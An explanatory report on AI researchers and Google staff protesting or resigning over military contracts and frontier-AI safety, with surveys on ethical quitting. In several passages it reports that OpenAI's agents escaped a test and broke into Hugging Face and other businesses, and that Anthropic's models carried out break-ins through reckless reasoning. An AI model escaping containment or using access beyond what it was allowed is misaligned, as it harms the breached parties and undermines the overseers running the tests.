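In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract stated that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful uses.

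Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes how he tried to work through the people with most influence:

1. In February he posted in an internal discussion channel and received over 125 heart reactions. He then wrote privately to the people who had reacted, and about 250 employees signed a petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, within a day or two.
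2. He met Dean for lunch in March and proposed that Dean lead a body to review military contracts.
3. On his own time, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms that would require human control over targeting and prevent mass profiling. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their own staff, who said he would not hear back for months.

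When Google signed the deal, Turner found he could no longer work, and he resigned. He writes that he had begun to think about leaving in February, when he realised Google would probably sign, and that he might have stayed only a few more months even without the deal. The deal may therefore have affected when he left more than whether he left. Turner has a stake in how his resignation is seen, and he warns that readers can't verify what he says about private conversations.

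In a separate letter, Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. More than 580 people had signed when the letter became public, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. By early May there were around 1,000 signers, a researcher told Nolan (2026) for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google replied in a staff memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to.

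Few people left at first. Turner knew of only one other person who had left, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security. He resigned in June, saying that Google's management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). OpenAI had also lost its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, over its own Pentagon deal in March.

More departures from Google DeepMind became public in October. The BBC spoke to several people who had resigned over military contracts or were leaving, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). One was Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who thought Google's oversight was too weak for military uses and for developing superintelligence safely. Another was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient.

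Liguori's resignation shows that a protest can take months to lead to a departure. She had worried about Nimbus before the Pentagon deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced that deal, by combining sick leave with holiday. She resigned about six months later, so a count of departures in the month after the announcement would have missed her.

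In her resignation letter, she also wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would have a net positive effect on society, so she might eventually have left even if Google had turned the Pentagon down.

Liguori's employment contract restricted her from criticising Google, but she spoke to reporters anyway. Google has since changed its position on gagging former staff, and Breese credits Liguori with helping to bring that about. She had failed to change the military contracts from inside, but speaking out as she left may have made it easier for others to explain why they were leaving.

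Staff disagreed about how much the company was losing. One told the BBC that "a lot of people" who felt strongly about the company's change of direction "have left". Another said that many motivated employees could leave, but that people early in their careers could replace them. As with transfers, these departures might leave fewer people to object next time.

The main disputes differ in how many people protested, resigned and lost their jobs.

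| Dispute at Google | Signed or took part | Reported resignations | Reported dismissals | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Nearly 4,000 | About 12 | None known | Let the contract lapse |
| Project Dragonfly, 2018 | About 1,400 | About 5 | None known | Dropped the project |
| Walkout, 2018 | 20,000 | Four of seven organisers left, for mixed or unknown reasons | None known | Ended forced arbitration for full-time staff |
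| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Nearly 200 signed a DeepMind letter on military contracts | No count | Over two dozen | Kept the contract |
| Pentagon deal, 2026 | About 1,000 | Four named people and some unnamed ones | None known | Kept the contract |

### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

Fewer people protested in 2026 than in 2018. The 2018 Maven petition drew almost 5% of Alphabet's staff, while the 1,000 signers in 2026 were only about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 people the company employed at the end of 2025. The 2026 count dates from about a week after the deal, so the final share may have been higher, but it would have had to grow roughly ninefold to match 2018. Google's leaders may have resisted partly because the protest was smaller. This doesn't explain why it was smaller, or show whether a larger one would have succeeded.

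#### The labour market

Belfield explained the early successes partly by the scarcity of people with AI skills. In his account, each side's bargaining power depends on the losses it can impose on the other for refusing an agreement and on how well it can bear its own. He opened by quoting Hassabis: "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet."

Former and current employees told Nolan that layoffs and spending on AI had since weakened that power. One of them was Laura Nolan (no known relation to the journalist), who had resigned over Maven. The fall in the US information sector's quit rate since 2022 fits their account.

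But a weaker job market better explains why Google ignored ordinary engineers than why it ignored leading AI researchers, whom companies were still competing to hire. Turner had guessed that 100 resignations by ordinary research engineers would make no difference, but that a threat to resign from one person as important as Dean might. He saw no sign that Dean ever made one. A weaker job market can't explain that, because Dean could presumably have worked almost anywhere.

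#### Dismissals and fear

Employees told the BBC they were afraid to speak, and Liguori said people feared for their careers and felt watched. Google says it has strict policies against retaliation and channels for raising concerns safely. The 2024 dismissals probably discouraged some people from signing in 2026, but they can't explain why reported protests had already fallen from their late-2010s peak. The earlier dismissals might explain that decline, if they were enough to change how employees behaved.

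More than 20 directors and vice presidents also signed the 2026 letter. Senior staff may feel safer because the company needs them, even though they have more to lose. If so, dismissals would mainly discourage junior staff from speaking out, and the number of signatures would understate junior staff's opposition.

#### Closed internal forums

Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher told the journalist that many colleagues had not heard of the Pentagon deal because the company never clearly announced it. This lack of awareness could explain much of the fall in signatures.

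This explanation is less convincing for what happened inside DeepMind. Turner found an active discussion channel there and collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. The people who built the models could still organise, but they could no longer easily reach the other staff who had made the Maven petition so large.

#### Politics and money

The Maven contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web, so Google's leaders could give it up without losing much. Refusing the employees' demands could have cost more if enough of them resigned. If replacing an engineer cost Google $300,000 in hiring and lost work, a dozen resignations would cost $3.6 million, about as much as a small contract, and 200 would cost $60 million.

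Google's leaders knew in 2026 that refusing the Pentagon could cost far more. When Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms, the government ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". If Google's leaders feared losing $1 billion in business, it would take more than 3,300 resignations, at a cost of $300,000 each, to outweigh that loss, which is over three times the number of people who had signed the letter. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate how the same protest could succeed against one contract and fail against another.

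This probably explains the decision better than fear or closed forums, which affect how many people protest rather than how leaders respond. However, Google had removed its promise not to build weapons from its public AI principles in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. Its leaders had already decided to keep that option open. Hassabis said in an interview that the company had changed its position partly because the world had become more dangerous, so some leaders may have come to believe the work was right.

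Google has also withdrawn from competitions for military contracts. In 2018, it dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, so Maven's small size does not fully explain why Google was cautious that year. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although its official reason was a lack of resources.

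#### Rivals and customers

Google could point out in 2026 that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Those deals weakened the argument that refusing would keep AI away from the military, and left objectors with fewer employers to move to. The argument was already somewhat weak in 2018, since Palantir took over Maven after Google left.

OpenAI's experience suggests that companies could still respond to pressure. After it signed its Pentagon deal, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and Kalinowski resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI and Google faced the same government and were hiring in the same labour market. The clearest difference is that OpenAI's customers joined the protest, while Google's deal came two months later and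 attracted less attention.

The 2018 protest also, probably unintentionally, made some Pentagon officials wary of Google. In March 2026, they were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. They were also concerned that several leading Google researchers had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The deal still went ahead, but a buyer that expects staff to revolt may prefer another supplier or insist on a contract that the company can't leave.

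### When a threat of mass exit works

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

The letter said that the board had jeopardised OpenAI's mission, but the employees' motive was not mainly ethical. Many were loyal to Altman, and they also stood to lose money. A planned share sale would have let them sell some of their holdings at a valuation of about $86 billion, and it was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart.

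Several conditions made the threat believable. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and match their pay, which removed most of the usual drawbacks of moving. Over 90% of the staff had signed, so nobody had to worry about resigning alone. OpenAI's value depended almost entirely on its employees, and a handful of directors could meet the demand immediately. The employees never had to carry out the threat, so we don't know how many would have left.

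Protesters at Google had almost none of these advantages. Few signers had another job waiting, and most of the obvious employers had accepted similar military contracts. Google also earns most of its money from products that would keep running if several hundred AI researchers left.

Turner points out another weakness. Suppose ten senior researchers agree to resign over a contract, but each will go only if at least seven of the others do. The company offers three of them a $15 million bonus to stay, and they accept. Each of the remaining seven can now count on only six others, so they all stay too. The company has ended the threat for $45 million without changing the contract or persuading anyone that it is right. Turner therefore built his plan around Dean alone, although he had arranged for several senior colleagues to support him. But that plan depended entirely on Dean, who had not agreed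 to it.

OpenAI's board could not easily have used this tactic, because it would have had to win over hundreds of people in a few days. Publishing the signatures also helped, because each employee could see how many others had signed. Turner's senior colleagues, by contrast, had promised their support in private.

Some staff at Google DeepMind in London have tried to gain leverage without threatening to resign. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions for about 1,000 employees. One of the unions said that 98% of its members who voted at DeepMind supported the bid, but there had been no vote of staff generally. They also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. These strikes could harm Google even if nobody left.

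They wanted Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The right to refuse would probably be the easiest for Google to grant, since it could keep its contracts. It might also prevent some resignations, though it would have made little difference to Liguori, who was already working on electricity grids.

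## Public resignations from AI companies

Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over its military work and publicly explained why. Other researchers have resigned from frontier AI companies and warned more broadly that the technology is becoming dangerous or that their employer is handling it badly. One resignation rarely slows a company, because colleagues can usually take over the work, but it may persuade outsiders to take the danger more seriously.

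### Why giving something up makes a warning credible

Any researcher who resigns gives up pay and unvested shares. One who criticises the company on the way out also loses most of the goodwill of former managers and the chance of returning that they could have kept by leaving quietly. Readers can treat these losses as evidence that the criticism is sincere.

Suppose a reader thinks a researcher who warns about AI is equally likely to be sincere or to be promoting the technology by making it sound powerful. If the researcher keeps the job, the warning does little to settle the question, because either kind of person could have written it. But suppose 2% of sincere researchers would quit and forfeit $2 million to publish the warning, while only 0.1% of promoters would. Someone who forfeits the money is then 20 times as likely to be sincere as not, so the reader should be about 95% confident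 that the person is sincere. Staying is almost no evidence against sincerity, because 98% of sincere researchers would stay, compared with 99.9% of promoters.

A sincere person can still be wrong about what AI will do. Some people also give up more than others when they resign. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still held shares in OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, was 75 when he left Google and could have retired anyway. Some people who resign gain an audience, or donors for a new organisation, which partly makes up for what they lose.

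### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, refused to sign. He had estimated his shares at about 85% of his family's net worth. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested shares. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents giving OpenAI broad powers to take shares back. Within days, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares, according to 不懂经.

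In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). They wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers because existing laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

The exit agreements make earlier departures hard to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI in 2023 and said nothing may have been content or protecting their savings. Public criticism by former employees became more common after the terms changed, but some of that increase could have come from people who had objected all along and could now say so.

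### The reasons people gave

Most of the best-known people who resigned gave more than one reason. The table lists the reason each person stressed most, along with a detail that complicates it.

| Person | Left | Main stated reason | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Wanted to speak freely about the danger of AI | Did not accuse Google of acting badly |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Soon joined Anthropic, a rival |
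| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Lost trust in the company's leaders | Also feared a catastrophe |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | A world "in peril" | Named threats well beyond AI |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Plans for advertising in ChatGPT | Did not think advertising was wrong in itself |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, around August 2026 | Doubted that Anthropic made the world better | Published his reasons three months later |
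| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | A race towards AI that nobody can control | Had moved there from OpenAI four months earlier |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Too little care as the company rushed between launches | Praised his colleagues |

#### Losing control of AI

Hinton had believed that AI as capable as people was decades away. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by the time he left Google, he thought it would come sooner and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He resigned so that he could talk about this without considering the effect on his employer. His departure therefore doesn't quite match the usual ethical resignation, in which the worker objects to something the company does.

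Coxon did blame his employers. He had spent three years helping to make models more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his resignation post in full. In it, Coxon argued that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought a private company should not take such a gamble. He hoped that American companies could agree to slow down together, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

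A conversation about Anthropic's research plans for the following year convinced Coxon to leave. According to 不懂经, some participants no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, or countries to cooperate. Coxon had assumed that society would be treating AI as an emergency by the time superintelligence was close. He planned to stop taking part, resign and probably tell everyone, but he had no idea what to do after that.

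#### Trust in the company's leaders

Leike helped lead OpenAI's work on keeping highly capable AI under human control. When he resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His move to Anthropic suggests he objected more to OpenAI's approach than to AI development itself. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month after disputes over safety. Lists of protest resignations often include him, but as of January 2025 he had not publicly criticised the company's approach, according to Nolan (2025).

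Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for OpenAI's major launches during his three and a half years there, objected to how the company worked. OpenAI had released products, looked for problems and then improved its safeguards. That had served it well when a mistake meant an embarrassing chatbot answer, but by 2026 its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Robinson explained his resignation in The Atlantic, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

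Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's error could not cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). If he is right, hiring more conscientious staff would not solve the problem, because they would still have too little time between launches.

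#### Advertising

Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in an essay for The New York Times. She had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and beliefs, and this information would be valuable to advertisers. She feared that nobody yet had the tools to understand such manipulation, let alone prevent it.

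OpenAI could have answered much of her objection by changing one plan, but Coxon would have been harder to satisfy because he objected to the race itself. The engineers Widder and colleagues studied also found it harder to resolve objections to a whole business than to a single feature.

#### Whether the company should exist

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he wrote that he had left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

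He argues that if staff believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping the company ahead seems like a way of helping the world, and each compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to justify. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Later, it came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause its own work under certain conditions even if its competitors did not.

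Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google. He also believes that Chinese developers benefited by training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. He was more troubled that people at Anthropic had an incentive to think badly of rivals. The more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the weaker the case for Anthropic to race against it, so people at Anthropic have a reason not to notice when OpenAI behaves well.

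He credits the company with publishing useful safety research, bringing in outside evaluators, delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving a substantial number of researchers to safety work. His claim is about the company's net effect, which nobody can measure because it depends on what OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

Zarkesh's doubts grew during the three months after he left, when he had hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere in the industry. The letter may therefore state his reasons more strongly than he would have on his last day. Until he published it, outsiders could not tell his departure from ordinary turnover.

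#### Exits with other motives, or none stated

Two cofounders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left within 24 hours of each other in the same week of February 2026 that Sharma and Hitzig resigned. Neither cofounder gave an ethical reason. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) still discussed departures from all three companies together and described a pattern of key safety staff leaving over ethical concerns, though it noted that the exact reasons varied. CNN (2026) also called the departures a wave.

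When Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned, he wrote a two-page letter about a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one, and about how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. He was also thinking of studying poetry. His role made the resignation look like a judgment on Anthropic's safety work, but the letter was less specific. Someone who leaves because the world's problems make the job feel too narrow may have no particular complaint about the employer.

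Other researchers left because they thought they could do the same kind of work better elsewhere. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies independently. He told New York Magazine that companies shouldn't grade their own homework. That is an ethical view about the industry, but it doesn't necessarily mean he found his old job objectionable.

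### How trust changed

New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees in October 2026, including Coxon, Kokotajlo and Brundage. According to 不懂经, they knew about the risks of AI before they joined, and some joined because of those risks. But their trust in the companies and company leaders changed after they joined.

Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on getting AI that is smarter than people to follow human wishes. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left that company too. By his account, OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and needed a story in which its competitors were evil. Despite this difference, he said, both companies concluded that they should build more powerful AI.

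Wu's complaint about Anthropic closely resembles Zarkesh's. They may not have reached it independently, since Zarkesh published after the interviews came out and had spoken with many people in the industry. But they had different jobs, and Wu could compare Anthropic with OpenAI from the inside.

Kokotajlo described the reasoning he kept hearing as a kind of moral debt. A company builds more of the technology it considers dangerous to gain money, influence and credibility, and promises to use them later for good, such as pushing for better regulation. Nobody has set a date for keeping that promise, and as long as a competitor is still advancing, the company can argue that it isn't yet time.

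Most of these people seem to have become disillusioned gradually. A worker who joins a company to influence it has to wait for a chance to do so, and may see one broken promise as an exception. This would explain why some resigned only after years of disagreement. But all eight had left, so their accounts don't show how many colleagues watched the same events and kept their trust, or lost it and stayed.

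### Fear and exhaustion

At first, Coxon's work felt much like other mathematical research, and he left the larger questions to other people. He told New York Magazine that by the end he was frightened of the models his team expected to train next. He also said that staying could be a way to cope with feeling powerless, because a researcher who watches the next model being trained at least feels involved, and so perhaps a little safer.

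Leaving can be frightening too. After Kokotajlo resigned, a researcher told him that he was now nobody and asked who would protect him. Former employees lose their income, their colleagues and their inside knowledge of what is coming. Zarkesh found it hardest to consider that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse. He thinks this is especially uncomfortable for people who see themselves as altruists, and that he recognised his own motivated reasoning only after he left.

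Overwork adds to this. Some employees described 90-hour weeks, and Robinson and his team were so busy moving from one release to the next that they barely had time to consider fundamental changes.

Strain makes it harder to tell why someone resigned. Exhaustion may make a researcher more receptive to arguments that the work is harmful, and fear of that harm may make long hours harder to bear. A long holiday might help distinguish the two, since it should relieve exhaustion but do little for someone who believes the next model could be catastrophic. These accounts come from a handful of people who had left, so they don't show how common such feelings are among current staff.

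### What followed

#### Attention

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had about 169 million views within a week. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. None of the earlier resignations had drawn such a quick response from politicians of different parties.

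Coxon's resignation gave Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, an occasion to publicly back his account of what people at the company believed. Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Their support may have helped as much as the resignation did, because readers who might suspect a former employee of holding a grudge had more reason to believe him when current employees took the risk of agreeing publicly.

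#### Company replies

Companies mostly answered by describing what they were already doing. After Robinson's essay, OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. This response addressed some of the failures Robinson described, but it didn't directly address his point that the company needed to work at a different pace.

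Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked on television whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he responded that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon, whose post had named both companies, rejected that description almost immediately.

#### Changes in policy

Several changes at OpenAI came soon after the September warnings. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group, which some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers said they had helped make the company friendlier to regulation, but an OpenAI spokesperson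 attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology.

If researchers had this influence, most of it came from people who still worked at the companies. Top AI researchers can earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and an investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. A public resignation could strengthen researchers' bargaining position by making the next departure seem more likely. But Curi's sources also said executives were responding to political hostility and safety incidents.

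The order of events suggests that the incidents mattered a great deal. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other business. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that the industry might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 3 September, state legislators called on AI companies to pace frontier AI development together, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Coxon resigned five days later, so his post can't have caused these events.

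He told Wired that the Hugging Face breach had helped spur him to speak (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). The breach probably contributed to both his resignation and the later policy changes, so a simple comparison of the companies' conduct before and after his post would overstate the post's effect.

#### Further exits

Robinson's resignation became public about four weeks after Coxon's. Joe Benton, who had called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", also left Anthropic's safety team. In October, more staff said they had left Google DeepMind over military work, and Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies. None of this shows that Coxon prompted the departures. Zarkesh had resigned before Coxon posted, though he later wrote that recent events had made him feel compelled to speak.

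There was also a run of exits in 2024. That August, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that nearly half of the company's staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. His estimate included people who left for any reason.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the three said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, they were dismissed rather than resigning over ethics. Robinson's resignation became public at about the same time, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch had reported no connection to the firings.

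### Objections to the warnings

Critics complained most often that Coxon had offered no evidence. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that Coxon had not named a dangerous project, released an email or described a specific decision that went wrong. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, said Coxon was not a whistleblower because he had revealed no private information about either company. The journalist Taylor Lorenz feared that such general warnings would frighten people and lead to bad policy.

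This criticism of the post is fair if it is read as a guide for regulators, but less convincing as a reason to dismiss what he said about his colleagues. He claimed that people building AI believed it could kill everyone, and several confirmed that they did, which is the best available evidence for that claim. Documents could not prove a prediction about future systems. Forlini also saw an advantage in the lack of detail, because others might now speak without feeling that they had to prove everything.

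Robinson's essay has less of this problem. He criticised a way of working he knew first-hand, pointed to specific failures and proposed a remedy that other industries already use.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, said he was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion after six weeks in the job. Coxon had actually been at Anthropic for about four months and had spent three years in the field. Four months is still a short time to judge whether a company can change, and Zarkesh, who worked there for nearly two years, is a better witness on that question.

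Some readers suspected that talk of extinction was marketing, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction. Coxon, however, reported that many executives and senior researchers choose calmer words for the press than they use in private, the opposite of what we might expect if companies used this fear mainly to sell AI. He may be mistaken about what they really think, but he gave up his shares, so he was probably not trying to promote the company.

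Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from harm that is already happening. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, gives data centres and the use of AI in war as examples. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, also rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the fear of it might strengthen the movement against the industry. It's unclear which effect is larger. Hitzig's resignation received far less attention than Coxon's, which fits Lennard's concern, but anger about data centres may have helped make Coxon's post popular.

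Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI and was one of the eight people New York Magazine interviewed, thought that discussions of AI safety were split between present problems such as bias and the distant possibility of extinction, and neglected the economic upheaval in between.

Security specialists disputed the diagnosis. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that improving security might be a more attainable first step than giving AI the right goals. Anthropic had first described its own break-ins more as operational failures than as alignment failures. By September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. These explanations are compatible, since a badly isolated test lets a reckless model do damage, but they lead to different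 conclusions about resigning. Engineers who see a security problem have a reason to stay and fix it, but they may not want to help build the next model if they think nobody knows how to control it.

### People with the same fears who stayed

Two OpenAI leaders voiced concern about AI around the time Coxon resigned but kept their jobs. The day before the resignation, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warned that the world was unprepared for what AI was becoming, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, posted within hours of Coxon that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

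Such fears were common among AI researchers long before 2026. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. The people who resign are therefore a small and unusual minority of those who have these fears.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier AI companies published the largest collective warning, a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). By early August it had more than 1,300. The signers included Anthropic cofounders and Pachocki.

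They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down immediately. That helps explain why so many people, including executives, could sign. An employee could support the statement without thinking their own company was doing anything wrong, because no company can slow all frontier AI development by itself.

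Signing was also much easier than resigning, because nobody had to give up shares and senior colleagues had signed the same text by name. Yet nearly a quarter of the first signers remained anonymous. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

Coxon's remedy was similar to theirs, since he also wanted the companies to slow down together. They disagreed about what to do until that happened. Marks pointed to less responsible competitors, and someone who stays can also argue that an agreement is easier to reach with people inside the companies who want it. Coxon answered that each new model brings the danger closer while everyone waits, and that researchers should not use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down.

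Zarkesh argued that those who stay and hope for an agreement to slow down face a practical difficulty, because any rule will suit some companies better than others. OpenAI, for example, had published figures on how well its models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress that might form the basis of a shared limit. Zarkesh called this an olive branch, but acknowledged that OpenAI might prefer that measure because it favoured OpenAI, and that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. He argued that Anthropic could always find a reasonable objection to such a proposal, and doubted that even people inside the company could tell whether they were objecting on safety grounds or because the rule would make them lose their lead.

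## How many say they would leave and how many do

Surveys can reach some of the people who leave over ethics without saying so publicly. Employment records don't show why anyone left, but they cover far more people and don't depend on what people remember or say they intend to do.

In surveys by the job site Indeed, the share of technology workers who said they would leave over a scandal ranged from about a quarter in Britain to nearly four-fifths in India. But big American companies seem to lose only about six extra employees per 1,000 when regulators impose very large penalties on them.

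### Workers who say they left over harm

The polling company Ipsos MORI asked 1,010 British technology workers what they had done, which is more useful than asking what they would do. It ran the survey online for Doteveryone, a think tank that promoted responsible technology, and *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reported the answers.

Of the respondents, 287 had seen a decision at work about a technology that they thought could harm people or society. Of those, 53 had left their company as a result. AI workers and senior managers were more likely to have seen such a decision and more likely to have left over one.

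| Group | Saw a potentially harmful decision | Left, out of those who saw one | Left, out of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology workers | 28% | 18% | 5% |
| AI workers | 59% | 27% | 16% |
| Senior managers | 47% | 26% | 12% |

The last column comes from multiplying the two before it. For AI workers, 27% of 59% is about 16%.

These percentages are totals for people's careers so far, not yearly rates, because the question had no time limit. If respondents had worked for ten years on average and nobody had left over harm more than once, about 0.5% would have left over harm in a typical year. That is about one in 20 voluntary departures at the 9.9% voluntary turnover that PwC found in US technology. The share would be one in ten if the average career were five years, and one in 40 if it were 20 years. Senior managers' longer careers may partly explain their higher figure.

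The same calculation gives a surprisingly high result for AI workers. If they had worked for five years on average, about 3% would have left over harm each year, or nearly a third of all voluntary departures. This may be because some had left earlier jobs outside AI. Someone who quit a gambling company in 2012 and later moved into machine learning would be counted in the 16%. The AI figure is also less certain because it comes from only part of the sample. If 100 respondents worked in AI, the 16% would have a margin of sampling error of about seven points.

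Respondents defined harm broadly. They mentioned addictive products, spying and job losses from automation, but also inadequate testing and products released too soon. The 5% therefore includes people who left over careless engineering as well as people who thought the product should not exist.

Respondents also judged for themselves why they had left, so the 5% may include some who would have taken another job anyway. But the survey covered people who worked in technology in 2019, so it missed anyone who had left the industry, including those with the strongest objections.

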